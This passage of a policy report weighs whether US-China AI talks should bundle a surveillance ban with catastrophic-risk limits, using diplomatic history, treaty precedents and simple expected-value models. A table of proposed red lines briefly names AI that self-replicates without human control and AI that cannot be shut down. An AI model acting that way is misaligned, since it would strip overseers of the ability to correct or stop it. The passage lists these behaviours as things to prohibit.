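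Chinese and American officials next discussed AI in September, during trade consultations, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Xi then made a state visit to Washington. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs listed eight results in *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), the seventh of which is an "AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits, together with a channel for AI incidents. The American wording, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), is almost identical but uses the name "Super Intelligence Dialogue" because Trump dislikes the term AI. Berkowitz pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that nobody had explained which incidents would be serious enough for the channel.

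Bessent announced around 11 November that the dialogue had begun, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that AI should not act on its own in major military operations, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese account in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) is vaguer. It reports that Xi called for cooperation against AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control, but doesn't mention a military commitment. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) noted that neither side had explained how the commitment would work.

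Surveillance does not appear in the White House's May list, Xinhua's November account or China's September list, though China's list is broad enough to include two giant pandas on lease to Zoo Atlanta. The American passage on AI from September covers only the dialogue and the incident channel. Officials may still have raised surveillance in private.

#### Chips and tariffs

The same leaders are also bargaining over trade. In September they extended their tariff truce by two months and kept working on tariff cuts covering about $30 billion of goods, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) lists those restrictions among the strains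 on relations.

Trump and Xi should meet again on 14 and 15 December at the G20 summit of large economies in Miami. Trump announced on 5 December that Xi would attend (Interfax, *Cи Цзиньпин примет участие в G20 во Флориде*, 2026). AsiaOne expects the tariff cuts and the future of the truce to be settled there. Washington had already stripped down the summit's agenda by July, according to Patrick's *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’* (2026), so there is little sign of a wider negotiation on AI.

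AI and trade talks run on the same schedule and involve some of the same negotiators, but neither government has publicly made one depend on the other. Bessent insisted that keeping humans in military decisions had "nothing to do with competition". The leaders made that commitment despite the new chip restrictions, which is some evidence that they can keep a shared safety concern separate from their rivalry.

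It is weak evidence for catastrophic-risk limits, though. A promise to keep a human involved requires neither side to give up much, and neither side has said how anyone would check it. A cap on training would restrict the competition itself. Bessent argued in the same interview that American companies needed to keep their technological lead as a defence against dangerous Chinese models, and a cap might stop them from extending that lead.

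### A list that already combines the issues

The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched in September 2025 during the UN General Assembly's annual meeting of leaders, is an example of bundling. Its more than 200 prominent signatories, including Nobel laureates and leading AI researchers, urged governments to agree on "red lines" for AI, with strong enforcement, by the end of 2026.

The organisers published eight examples of possible red lines. The last column below uses this report's definition of catastrophic-risk limits, not the organisers' categories.

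| Example | Restricts a use or a system's behaviour? | Catastrophic-risk limit? |
|---|---|---|
| AI control over launching nuclear weapons | Use | Yes |
| Weapons that kill without meaningful human control | Use | Depends on scale |
| Mass surveillance and social scoring | Use | No |
| AI that poses as a human without disclosing it | Use | No |
| AI agents that could disrupt critical infrastructure | Behaviour | Yes |
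| Help with weapons of mass destruction | Behaviour | Yes |
| AI that copies or improves itself without human control | Behaviour | Yes |
| AI that humans can't immediately shut down | Behaviour | Yes |

The signed statement does not mention surveillance, though it lists "systematic human rights violations" among the risks of AI. The surveillance example is in the questions and answers published alongside it. The signatures therefore show wide support for having red lines, but not for any particular one, and certainly not for refusing a deal on weapons of mass destruction unless it also covers surveillance. The Call gives examples of red lines and does not require governments to accept them all together.

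Gathering signatures for a long list is also much easier than negotiating one, because scientists who sign give up nothing, while a government that relies on surveillance would give up a lot if social scoring were banned.

The organisers argued that a surveillance red line could win broad agreement because UNESCO's member states had already accepted one. In 2021 all 193, including China, adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI that opposes using AI for social scoring or mass surveillance. This shows that China can accept such wording, but the recommendation is not binding, China kept using AI for surveillance, and the United States was not a UNESCO member at the time.

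### The case for bundling

Catastrophic-risk limits could make surveillance worse. To enforce a cap on training, governments would have to track who uses large amounts of computing power and for what. Beijing might also want advanced chips in return for accepting the cap, and its security agencies could use some of them to search video and messages. And if only a few licensed organisations could build the most capable systems, governments would find it easier to control them. A surveillance ban could therefore guard against a side effect of the limits. This is inference, because no such treaty exists, but negotiators would have to plan for these risks before signing one.

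#### Support at home and in Europe

A surveillance ban could also win supporters whom the catastrophic-risk limits alone would not. Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November 2026 elections and will take control in January 2027. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, the law firm WilmerHale says it expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda. Some of its members might hesitate to approve an AI deal with Beijing that ignored human rights, and a surveillance ban would give them a reason to support it.

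Nobody has counted how many legislators would change their votes. The best available clue is an April 2024 vote in the House of Representatives on whether American agencies should need a warrant to search for Americans' messages in a foreign-intelligence database. The proposal failed in a 212 to 212 tie, with more Republicans than Democrats voting for it. Many legislators in both parties therefore care about surveillance, but a Democratic majority doesn't guarantee support for limits on it. Some members might also support a ban on China's practices but reject one that applied to their own government's.

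The new majority can't negotiate a treaty by itself, because Trump will still conduct the talks. A treaty would also need 67 votes in the Senate, including some from Republicans. Congress would have more influence over a deal that needed American legislation, because a majority in either house could refuse to pass it.

European governments have a clearer record on surveillance. The European Union's AI Act already forbids social scoring and restricts the police's use of live face recognition in public places. Europe's support would help enforce any limit on computing power, because the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. But adding a surveillance ban gains that support only if European governments would otherwise have stayed out. They may well sign catastrophic-risk limits without a ban, and nothing in the AI Act suggests that they would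 refuse.

Civil-society groups could campaign for a combined treaty if they trusted its inspections. The Global Call shows that AI scientists and human-rights advocates can work together.

#### Paying Beijing for a ban

American and Chinese officials are already discussing tariffs and rare earths, so they have something to trade. Participants in an unofficial dialogue in October 2025 agreed that the two sides should ease their disputes through negotiation, according to a text published by NCUSCR (2026), an American group that promotes contact with China. These disputes include tariffs, rare earths and the Entity List, an American list of foreign organisations that need special permission to buy American technology.

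The Entity List is particularly relevant because Washington has used it against surveillance. In October 2019 it added Hikvision, SenseTime and other Chinese companies, accusing them of helping to repress Uyghurs and other minorities in Xinjiang. Offering to remove them in return for verified changes would give Chinese companies a reason to argue for a deal. But the listing hasn't led Beijing to give up its surveillance systems, so removal may not matter much to the officials who run those systems.

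Suppose the limits alone are worth 4 to Beijing, and it would lose 6 from a narrow ban. The package would leave it 2 worse off, but adding tariff cuts worth 3 would turn that into a gain of 1, and it might sign. If Beijing would lose 20 from a broader ban, Washington would have to find concessions worth more than 16. Even with those concessions, the limits alone would be the better deal if the ban's joint value were negative, as the shipyard clause's was.

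Chips may be a less attractive offer than they seem. Bessent said Nvidia's H200 is the best chip Chinese companies can buy with a licence, but that there have been few orders for it because China is trying to build its own. Beijing would probably value better chips, but Washington has just tightened the rules on them. Selling them would also give China more computing power for surveillance and dangerous models.

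#### Shared inspections

A surveillance ban and catastrophic-risk limits could share some inspections. Suppose an inspection system for chips and data centres costs governments 3 units, and checks on police systems cost 4 more. A separate surveillance treaty might cost the full 7 if no inspection system existed yet, while including the ban in a joint treaty would add only 4.

A surveillance ban negotiated later could still use the inspections set up for catastrophic-risk limits. But negotiators who ignored surveillance at the start might agree to rules that keep inspectors out of every police or intelligence facility, and supporters of a ban would then have to reopen a finished treaty. Sharing inspections may save little, though, because the two kinds overlap only in part.

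#### A second agreement that never comes

Once Beijing has the catastrophic-risk agreement it wants, other governments will have less to offer it for a surveillance ban. Two past negotiations offer some support for this concern. Gorbachev dropped his demand for limits on missile defence to get a treaty on intermediate-range missiles, and never got them. The United States later left the existing Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, in 2002. At the WTO, the three Singapore issues that members dropped in 2004 never returned to the Doha Round.

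These examples show that an issue can stay dropped for good, but not that insisting on it would have worked. Reagan had already refused Gorbachev's package, and the Cancún meeting had already failed with the Singapore issues on the agenda, so in both cases the side that dropped its demand may have given up very little.

Surveillance could also become harder to limit over time. A government that can find its opponents before they organise may face less pressure at home, and companies that sell the systems will lobby to keep their business. If so, waiting ten years for a better moment could leave reformers worse off than they are now. This is one of the better arguments for acting early, but it supports a separate surveillance campaign as much as it supports tying a ban to catastrophic-risk limits.

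### The case for keeping the issues apart

Chinese leaders have repeatedly described domestic political control as non-negotiable. A 2011 government white paper listed China's political system and overall social stability among its "core interests", along with its territory. In Lima in November 2024, Xi told President Biden that China's four red lines in its relations with the United States included democracy and human rights, and China's "path and system".

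At the same meeting, Xi and Biden agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Beijing accepted this narrow limit on AI the same day it ruled out pressure over human rights, which is about as direct a test of keeping the two issues separate as the record offers. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on constructive strategic stability* (2026) reports that Xi made a similar point during the September 2026 visit, when he spoke of the two countries' different "social systems and development paths".

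These positions are documented, but the claim that Beijing would reject every surveillance ban is an inference from them. The UNESCO recommendation suggests that Beijing's response would depend on the terms. China might accept a weak promise or a rule aimed at private companies, but an enforceable ban on police use would be much closer to what Xi described as a red line.

The Chinese word *anquan* creates a further difficulty because it means both "safety" and "security". In one of Xinhua's English reports on the Shenzhen meeting, Xi warns of AI's "safety risks", but a longer version published less than an hour later uses "security risks". An official could see AI that helps people organise protests as an *anquan* risk, and AI surveillance as protection against it. This vagueness has so far helped the two sides to agree, but a combined treaty might force them to settle what the word means.

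#### More people who can refuse

Treasury Secretary Bessent speaks for Washington on the AI dialogue, and on the Chinese side, AI came up in talks led by economic officials. A surveillance ban would affect two Chinese ministries that these officials don't run, the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, and the Ministry of State Security, which handles intelligence. Party leaders would be unlikely to sign without consulting them.

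Judging by their responsibilities, these ministries could block a linked deal, and they would have strong reasons to try. Under a separate agreement on catastrophic risks, they might worry about foreign inspectors, but they would keep their surveillance systems.

The same problem exists in Washington. The National Security Agency collects communications abroad on a vast scale, and American police forces use face recognition. In 2013, after Edward Snowden revealed how much the agency collected, Brazil and Germany proposed a UN resolution on digital privacy. Before the General Assembly adopted it, the United States and some of its intelligence partners worked to weaken its language on surveillance of people in other countries, even though the resolution was not binding.

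An American government might therefore refuse a ban that applied to both countries, or ask for a national security exception, as European governments did in the AI Act. But China could use the same exception, and then the ban would stop very little. If the treaty instead banned Chinese practices but allowed similar American ones, China would have an easy reason to reject it.

Trump may not want catastrophic-risk limits either. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that at Shenzhen he warned that regulation could hold back innovation, while Xi called for human control. If Washington is the main obstacle, the effect of a surveillance ban on Beijing matters less than people usually assume. A ban would give a reluctant American president another reason, or an excuse, to refuse.

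#### A demand that looks hostile

Chinese officials could also take the demand as an attack on the Communist Party. Asia Times (2026) reports that before the September summit, Chinese state media and commentators were arguing that Washington wanted AI talks because it feared losing the race. They expected Washington to tighten its controls on China's AI industry further. People who hold that view would probably see a surveillance ban as a way to weaken the government.

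The only earlier round of official talks, held in Geneva in May 2024, went badly. The American delegation raised concerns about China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese delegation complained about American restrictions on its technology. No second round followed before Trump and Xi revived the idea in 2026. An election and a tariff war came in between, so the gap can't simply be blamed on that exchange. But the exchange shows how easily each side's complaints can fill an agenda meant for shared risks.

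If Beijing saw the demand for a surveillance ban as hostile, the damage could last even after Washington dropped it. Suppose the limits have a 30% chance of success while Beijing believes the talks are about safety, but only a 20% chance once it suspects another purpose. Withdrawing the ban might not restore the original 30%. No study has measured this effect in AI talks, and a private question from one official to another would risk much less than a public ultimatum.

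Current evidence suggests that tying a surveillance ban to catastrophic-risk limits would probably make an agreement with China less likely. The evidence that Beijing would resist comes from its own leaders, and Washington's record gives the United States reasons to resist too. The evidence that linking the two would help comes mostly from groups that favour a ban, and nobody knows whether they would withhold support from limits that came without one. Linking them could still be worthwhile, because an agreement that included both would be worth more.

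### When is the larger agreement worth the lower chance?

A government or campaign group deciding whether to bundle needs five numbers:

- C is the value of catastrophic-risk limits.
- S is the value of a surveillance ban.
- p₀ is the chance of agreeing on the limits without the ban.
- p₁ is the chance of agreeing on the limits and the ban as one package.
- q is the chance of winning the ban separately.

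Failure is worth zero. The package gives an average value of p₁(C + S), while separate efforts give p₀C + qS. Bundling is better only if

p₁(C + S) > p₀C + qS

Dividing both sides by C + S gives the lowest chance of success at which the package breaks even:

p₁ = (p₀C + qS) / (C + S)

The chance the package needs is an average of p₀ and q, weighted by how much each agreement is worth. It is close to p₀ if the limits matter much more than the ban, and moves towards q if the ban matters more.

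Suppose the catastrophic-risk limits are worth 10 and have a 30% chance of agreement if negotiated alone, while the surveillance ban is worth 2 and has a 10% chance. Negotiating them separately has an expected value of 0.30 × 10 + 0.10 × 2 = 3.2. The package is worth 12 if it succeeds, so its chance of agreement, p₁, must exceed 3.2/12, or about 27%, to do better. Bundling is therefore worse than separate negotiations if it lowers the chance of agreement on the limits by more than about three percentage points.

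If the ban is worth 10, like the limits, separate efforts have an expected value of 4 and the package is worth 20 if agreed, so p₁ must exceed 0.20. Someone who values the two equally can therefore accept a fall in the chance of agreement from 30% to just above 20%.

Other assumptions change the required chance a great deal:

| Assumptions | Required p₁ if the ban is worth 2 | Required p₁ if the ban is worth 10 |
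|---|---|---|
| Limits 30% likely alone, ban 10% | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| Limits 30%, and a separate ban impossible | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Limits 30%, ban also 30% | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Limits 60%, ban 10% | 0.52 | 0.35 |
| Limits 5%, ban 10% | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Limits 30%, ban 10%, but longer talks cut the value of the limits in the package from 10 to 8 | 0.32 | 0.22 |

The second row supports bundling if a later ban will never come, as some people fear. Even then, someone who values the ban at 2 can accept a fall in the chance of agreement only from 30% to 25%. In the third row, the ban has as good a chance by itself as the limits, so bundling is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of agreement.

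The final row shows the effect of delay. AI companies would keep developing more powerful systems while governments argued over surveillance, and the limits might arrive too late to prevent some of the harm. With that delay, if the ban is worth only 2, the package would need a better chance of being agreed than the limits alone.

#### One forecast, two answers

Adding a surveillance ban to catastrophic-risk limits could raise support in one country and lower it in the other. Suppose the limits alone have a 50% chance of approval in Washington and a 60% chance in Beijing. If the two decisions are independent, the chance that both approve is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30. Now suppose the ban raises the chance in Washington to 80% by winning over senators concerned about rights, but halves the chance in Beijing to 30%. The chance that both approve the package is then 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24.

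| Value of the ban | Chance the package needs | Chance it has | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.24 | Separate efforts |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.24 | Bundle |

Two people who agree on every forecast could still disagree about bundling because one values a ban more. If the chance of China agreeing fell to 20%, the package would have only a 16% chance, and both people should choose separate efforts.

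Doubts about enforcement also raise the required p₁. Suppose a ban would be worth 10 if governments obeyed it, but the chance that they would is only one in four. A signed ban is then worth 2.5 on average, and the required p₁ rises from 0.20 to 0.26. People who argue for bundling because surveillance is a terrible harm need to show that a treaty would reduce that harm.

#### Which inputs does anyone know?

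Nobody knows any of the five. The United States and China have never agreed to cap the capabilities of their AI systems, so there is no past success rate from which to estimate p₀. The agreements of 2026 suggest it is above zero, but a dialogue and an incident channel are much smaller commitments than a limit on training. Trump's opposition to global regulation lowers the estimate while he is president, and a serious AI accident could raise it quickly.

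The package's chance, p₁, is even harder to estimate, because it depends on how two secretive security establishments would react to a text that nobody has drafted. The decision depends most on the gap between p₀ and p₁, which could be small for a ban on social scoring and very large for a ban on police face recognition. As for q, voluntary principles exist, but Beijing has never accepted an enforceable limit on its own surveillance.

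The values someone assigns to the catastrophic-risk limits (C) and the surveillance ban (S) depend partly on facts and partly on moral priorities. Someone who thinks advanced AI could kill most of humanity may rate the limits at many times the value of a ban, while someone who expects AI surveillance to make dictatorships permanent may rate the two about equally. Both would also need to judge how much risk the limits would remove and how many people the ban would protect.

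The rule treats each agreement as a complete success or failure, but real treaties can be weak, late or widely ignored. It also assumes that the first set of talks doesn't change the chances of the second. A successful agreement on catastrophic risks might build trust and raise q, or it might use up concessions that could have secured a ban. The numbers in this section illustrate the rule and have no evidence behind them, so they can't serve as forecasts.

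## Can surveillance be addressed without making the whole deal depend on it?

Governments could pursue a surveillance ban without making the whole deal depend on it. They could put it in an optional part of the same treaty, sign it separately with willing countries, return to it after settling the catastrophic-risk limits, or ask for something narrower. These options differ mainly in what happens when a country refuses.

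| Design | If a country refuses the surveillance commitment |
|---|---|
| Tie-in | It can't join the catastrophic-risk limits either |
| Optional protocol | It can still join the limits |
| Separate agreement | Willing countries sign without it |
| Limits first, surveillance later | The limits stay in force and the later talks fail |
| Narrower commitment | The result depends on the design, but the country has less reason to refuse |

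### Optional protocols

A framework convention is a treaty that sets general rules and leaves specific subjects to attached agreements called protocols. The Helsinki talks separated subjects into baskets, but every state then signed the whole Final Act. When protocols are optional, each state can choose which ones to sign.

The United Nations' *Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons* (1980) lets countries accept some of its protocols without accepting all of them. It began with three protocols, on weapons whose fragments X-rays can't detect, on mines and booby traps, and on incendiary weapons such as firebombs. Governments later added protocols on blinding lasers and on unexploded munitions left behind by wars. A country must accept at least two protocols when it joins. It can add others at any time, and it can leave one without leaving the rest.

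The minimum stops countries from joining without accepting any specific limits. The original three protocols could be combined in eight ways, and the minimum excluded the four in which a country accepted none or only one.

The United States used this choice to join in 1995 with only the protocols on fragments and mines, and it didn't accept the one on incendiary weapons until 2009, according to the United Nations Treaty Collection's *Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons*. When it did, it reserved the right to use these weapons on military targets among civilians if it judged that other weapons would do more harm. At least ten European governments objected. China accepted all three protocols in 1982, although it had complained on signing that the convention had no system for verifying violations.

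By March 2025 the convention had 128 members, according to the UN disarmament office's list, *High Contracting Parties and Signatories CCW*. Of these, 117 had accepted the protocol on incendiary weapons and 99 had accepted the one on unexploded munitions. Many of them probably gave up little, because they had no plans to use those weapons. A government that relies on AI surveillance would give up much more by accepting a ban on it.

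If an AI treaty copied the two-protocol rule and had only two protocols, one on catastrophic risks and one on surveillance, members would have to accept both, so the rule would be a tie-in. If it had three, a country could skip the catastrophic-risk limits by accepting the other two. Drafters could instead put the catastrophic-risk limits in the main treaty, which every member would have to accept, and require members to choose at least one of several surveillance protocols.

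Suppose the catastrophic-risk limits are worth 4 to Beijing, and it would lose 6 from a protocol on police surveillance, 2 from one on social scoring and 1 from one on exports of surveillance systems. If it had to accept all three, it would lose 5 overall and refuse. If it had to accept only one, it would choose exports and gain 3. But if it would lose more than 4 from even the easiest protocol, requiring one would block the limits just as requiring all three would. If no protocol were required, Beijing would accept the limits and probably none of the protocols, so the surveillance ban would not restrain one of the governments it was meant to restrain.

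#### When one country can block a protocol

A country that can decline a protocol may also be able to stop others from writing it. Members of the weapons convention decide by consensus, so any of them can block a new protocol. In November 2026 they discussed weapons that use AI to select and attack targets without human control. They agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

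Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that a clear majority had supported negotiating a binding protocol. Løvold works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for such rules. In the last hours, supporters offered a more modular text, "an instrument containing binding and non-binding provisions", which might have let governments commit firmly on some points and loosely on others. They then weakened it further, but Russia still refused to accept the word "negotiate".

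An AI treaty could avoid this problem by letting willing members adopt a surveillance protocol by majority vote. Governments that disliked the protocol might resist that rule, but they would lose only the power to stop others, since they would not have to join.

### A separate agreement among willing states

States have left the weapons convention's consensus process before. In Dublin in 2008, a group of them adopted a ban on cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over a wide area (UK government, *Convention on Cluster Munitions*, 2010). Members of the older convention kept working on a weaker protocol. One draft, from the United Nations (2010), would have let countries put off parts of the ban for up to eight years, but the members never adopted it. The Dublin treaty has more than 100 members, but the United States, Russia and China have not joined.

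The closest parallel for AI is a convention on human rights, democracy and the rule of law drawn up by the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 countries, separate from the European Union. Eleven other states, including the United States and Japan but not China, took part in the negotiations, according to an explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024).

The treaty text published by the Council of Europe (2024) requires members to ensure that AI used by public authorities, or by companies acting for them, is consistent with human rights. Its preamble opposes using AI for "arbitrary or unlawful surveillance". But members can exempt activities that protect their national security interests, as long as these comply with international law, and the treaty does not cover national defence.

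These exceptions remove much of the purpose of a surveillance ban. A government could describe a system for tracking protesters as a national security measure, and critics would then have to show that the system broke some other human-rights rule. Francesca Fanucci, a legal expert at the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law quoted by SecurityWeek, said the convention's wording was so broad and full of caveats that it raised serious questions about enforcement. Even governments that support rules on AI and human rights have protected their own security agencies. The European Union's AI Act also excludes systems used only for national security, according to an EU document published by EU Monitor.

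By late October 2026, 20 countries, including the United States, and the European Union had signed the convention, but only the European Union had ratified it, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*. The convention needs five ratifications to take effect, including three from members of the Council of Europe, according to the law article *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The European Union is not a member, so the convention still needed at least four more ratifications, including three from members.

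A separate surveillance agreement would help the catastrophic-risk talks considerably because Beijing couldn't block it and wouldn't have to respond to it. The agreement could still restrain police and intelligence agencies in democracies. The Council of Europe's convention allows further agreements on specific subjects, so its members could add one on surveillance with a narrower security exception.

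However, the agreement would do little for people in countries that stayed out. As with human-rights conditions in trade agreements, the governments most willing to sign might be the ones with the least to change. If members later refused to sell chips to nonmembers, more countries might join. But that would be a form of participation linkage, and it could bring the surveillance dispute back into the talks with Beijing.

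### Limits first, surveillance later

Governments could also sign the catastrophic-risk limits now and promise to negotiate over surveillance by a fixed date. The United States and the Soviet Union tried something similar with nuclear weapons in 1972. They signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which had no end date, and an interim agreement that capped long-range missile launchers for five years. The interim agreement also committed them to keep negotiating towards fuller limits. American negotiators warned that if the two countries didn't reach a fuller agreement within five years, the United States might have grounds to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty.

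The five-year limits expired in October 1977 without a replacement. Both governments said they would keep observing them, and the United States stayed in the missile-defence treaty for another 25 years. The promised talks did produce a second arms agreement, SALT II, which the two governments signed in 1979, but the US Senate never approved it. The American warning had little force because acting on it would have meant leaving a treaty that the United States still valued.

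A similar warning in an AI treaty might also fail. If the limits made Americans and Europeans safer, their governments would probably keep them even if talks on surveillance stalled.

#### Who gains from going first

In the river model by Horstmann, Markusen and Robles, the country that settled its favoured issue first gained at the other's expense. If Beijing wanted catastrophic-risk limits more than other governments did, it could secure them first and then hold out over surveillance. If Washington wanted the limits more, Beijing might insist on settling chips or tariffs first.

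Governments could try to remove this advantage by settling the limits first but not applying them until they had also agreed on surveillance. The economist Chaim Fershtman showed that this gives the same result as negotiating the two issues together, unless they differ greatly in size. For AI, this approach would tie the limits to surveillance, because the limits would have no effect while governments were still negotiating the surveillance terms.

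In some cases the order makes no difference. If A would refuse the farm deal in any separate talks, settling the river issue first gives each country what it would get from separate talks held at the same time. Similarly, if Beijing would refuse a surveillance ban in any separate talks, the ban's supporters would lose nothing if the catastrophic-risk limits were negotiated first, unless a package combining the two could have secured the ban.

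If there is some chance of a later surveillance ban, its supporters should keep something to offer for it. Washington could trade tariff cuts for the catastrophic-risk limits and save any removal of surveillance companies from the Entity List for later talks on police cameras. Beijing might demand both concessions at the start, though, and Washington would then have to decide whether holding one back for the second negotiation was worth the risk to the first.

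### The Law of the Sea package

The 1982 United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea takes the opposite approach. A country that joins can't make reservations, meaning statements that exempt it from particular rules, unless the convention expressly allows them. The convention gave coastal states control over fish and minerals up to 200 nautical miles from their shores, gave naval powers rights of passage through straits, and promised developing countries a share of the benefits from deep-seabed mining. Free use of reservations would have let countries keep what they had gained and cancel what they had given in return.

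The convention has about 170 members, including China. President Reagan refused to sign it, mainly because of its rules on seabed mining. Governments largely rewrote those rules in 1994, and most other rich countries then joined. The United States signed the 1994 changes, but the full Senate has never voted on the convention. The US government treats most of the navigation rules as customary law, which binds countries whether or not they have joined a treaty. It can therefore claim many of the package's benefits without joining.

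The ban on reservations has not prevented disputes over compliance either. In 2006 China used a permitted exception to exclude disputes over sea boundaries and some other subjects from compulsory settlement. An international tribunal later decided it could still hear much of a case brought by the Philippines. In 2016 it ruled against many of China's claims in the South China Sea, and China rejected the ruling.

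The Law of the Sea could survive without the United States, partly because the American navy largely followed its rules anyway. Catastrophic-risk limits would be less robust, because if the United States or China stayed out and kept training more dangerous systems, 170 other members could not make up for it. A treaty that allowed no reservations would prevent members from exempting themselves from parts of the surveillance ban, but it could drive away a country the limits need to work. If drafters allowed reservations to the surveillance clause, the clause would be close to an optional protocol.

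### Asking for less

Governments could also narrow the surveillance commitment so that more of them would accept it. Two limited versions would each address a real harm without restricting most domestic surveillance.

#### Rules on exports

Governments could require companies to get a licence before selling AI surveillance systems abroad, and refuse it if the buyer was likely to use them for repression. There is a partial precedent in the Wassenaar Arrangement, a voluntary export-control group of about 40 countries, whose members added some internet surveillance equipment to their list of controlled goods in 2013. Each government still decides which sales to allow. Russia is a member, but China is not. A 2021 European Union law goes further by letting authorities require licences for unlisted surveillance products that might be used for internal repression.

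The Chinese government might find a rule on surveillance exports easier to accept because its police could keep their own systems. The rule would mainly affect companies and trade officials, who are less likely than security agencies to see it as a threat to the government's survival. Chinese companies would lose sales, but so would American, European and Israeli ones.

An export rule would also be easier to enforce than a domestic ban. Cameras and servers cross borders, and competitors would have a reason to report illegal sales. If one country broke the rule, others could punish it by letting their own companies back into the market, whereas a domestic ban has no such penalty. But this would hurt the people under surveillance in the buying country, so governments that cared about them might be reluctant to do it.

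An export rule would not help people living under surveillance systems made in their own country, including most people under surveillance in China. Buyers could also develop their own systems or adapt general-purpose AI models, so the rule would probably slow the spread of AI surveillance rather than stop it.

#### A guarantee about inspections

The other narrow version would be a promise that governments won't use catastrophic-risk inspections to monitor citizens, a danger the limits themselves create. Inspectors might record how many chips a data centre has and how much computing each large customer uses, but they could not read users' messages or pass records to the police for other purposes.

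The Chemical Weapons Convention, which the United States and China have both joined, offers a legal model for limiting what inspectors learn and disclose. Its inspectors may ask only for the information they need and must keep it confidential. During some inspections, a country can protect unrelated secrets by covering equipment or logging off computers. These rules are meant to protect governments and companies, so an AI treaty would have to extend them to people whose data passes through an inspected site.

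Foreign inspectors could not easily check what a country's police did with records that its own regulators had collected, so the safest approach would be to avoid collecting personal data at all. Regulators would learn little about individual citizens from counting chips, but they could learn a great deal from logs of what each person asked an AI system.

This guarantee would give negotiators little more to bargain over, because it concerns how countries carry out the limits. Beijing might even welcome it as protection against foreign spying. It would leave every existing camera in place, so it could not replace a surveillance ban. But negotiators could include it even if they postponed every other question about surveillance.

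### Would the ban be dropped for good?

People who favour linking the two issues can object that all these designs let governments sign the easy part and forget the rest, and the precedents give them some support. The United States took 14 years to accept the protocol on incendiary weapons, and then only with a large exception. The weapons convention has a review conference every five years, according to UNODA, but autonomous weapons stayed on the agenda for more than a decade without producing a binding rule. A review date in an AI treaty could keep surveillance under discussion, but it could not make governments agree.

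But the United States eventually accepted that protocol, and supporters of a ban on cluster munitions got a treaty after they stopped waiting for consensus. An issue handled separately can stay unsettled for years and still make progress later. None of these cases shows what linking the issues would have achieved. If the United States had been forced to accept all three weapons protocols or none in 1995, it might have accepted the third one earlier or joined none of them.

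Governments can sometimes rescue part of a failed package, which partly answers the objection from supporters of separate agreements that a failed package protects no one. In the earlier invented figures, the limits have a 30% chance alone and the package has a 24% chance. If governments tried the package first and, when it failed, secured the limits alone in about 8% of cases, their overall chance of getting the limits would still be 30%.

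If Beijing expected a later offer without the surveillance ban, it would have a reason to refuse the package and wait. If the package's chance of success fell to 5%, governments would need about a 26% chance of securing the limits after it failed. A government that ruled out a later offer might get a better response, but only if Beijing believed it, and it would lose the limits if Beijing still refused.

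Rescuing a deal can also take a long time. Gorbachev and Reagan signed their missile treaty 14 months after the package failed at Reykjavik, but WTO members took ten years after Cancún to conclude the agreement on trade facilitation. A 14-month delay might be tolerable for catastrophic-risk limits, although AI companies could train several new generations of models in that time. After a ten-year delay, the limits could come too late to prevent the harms they target.
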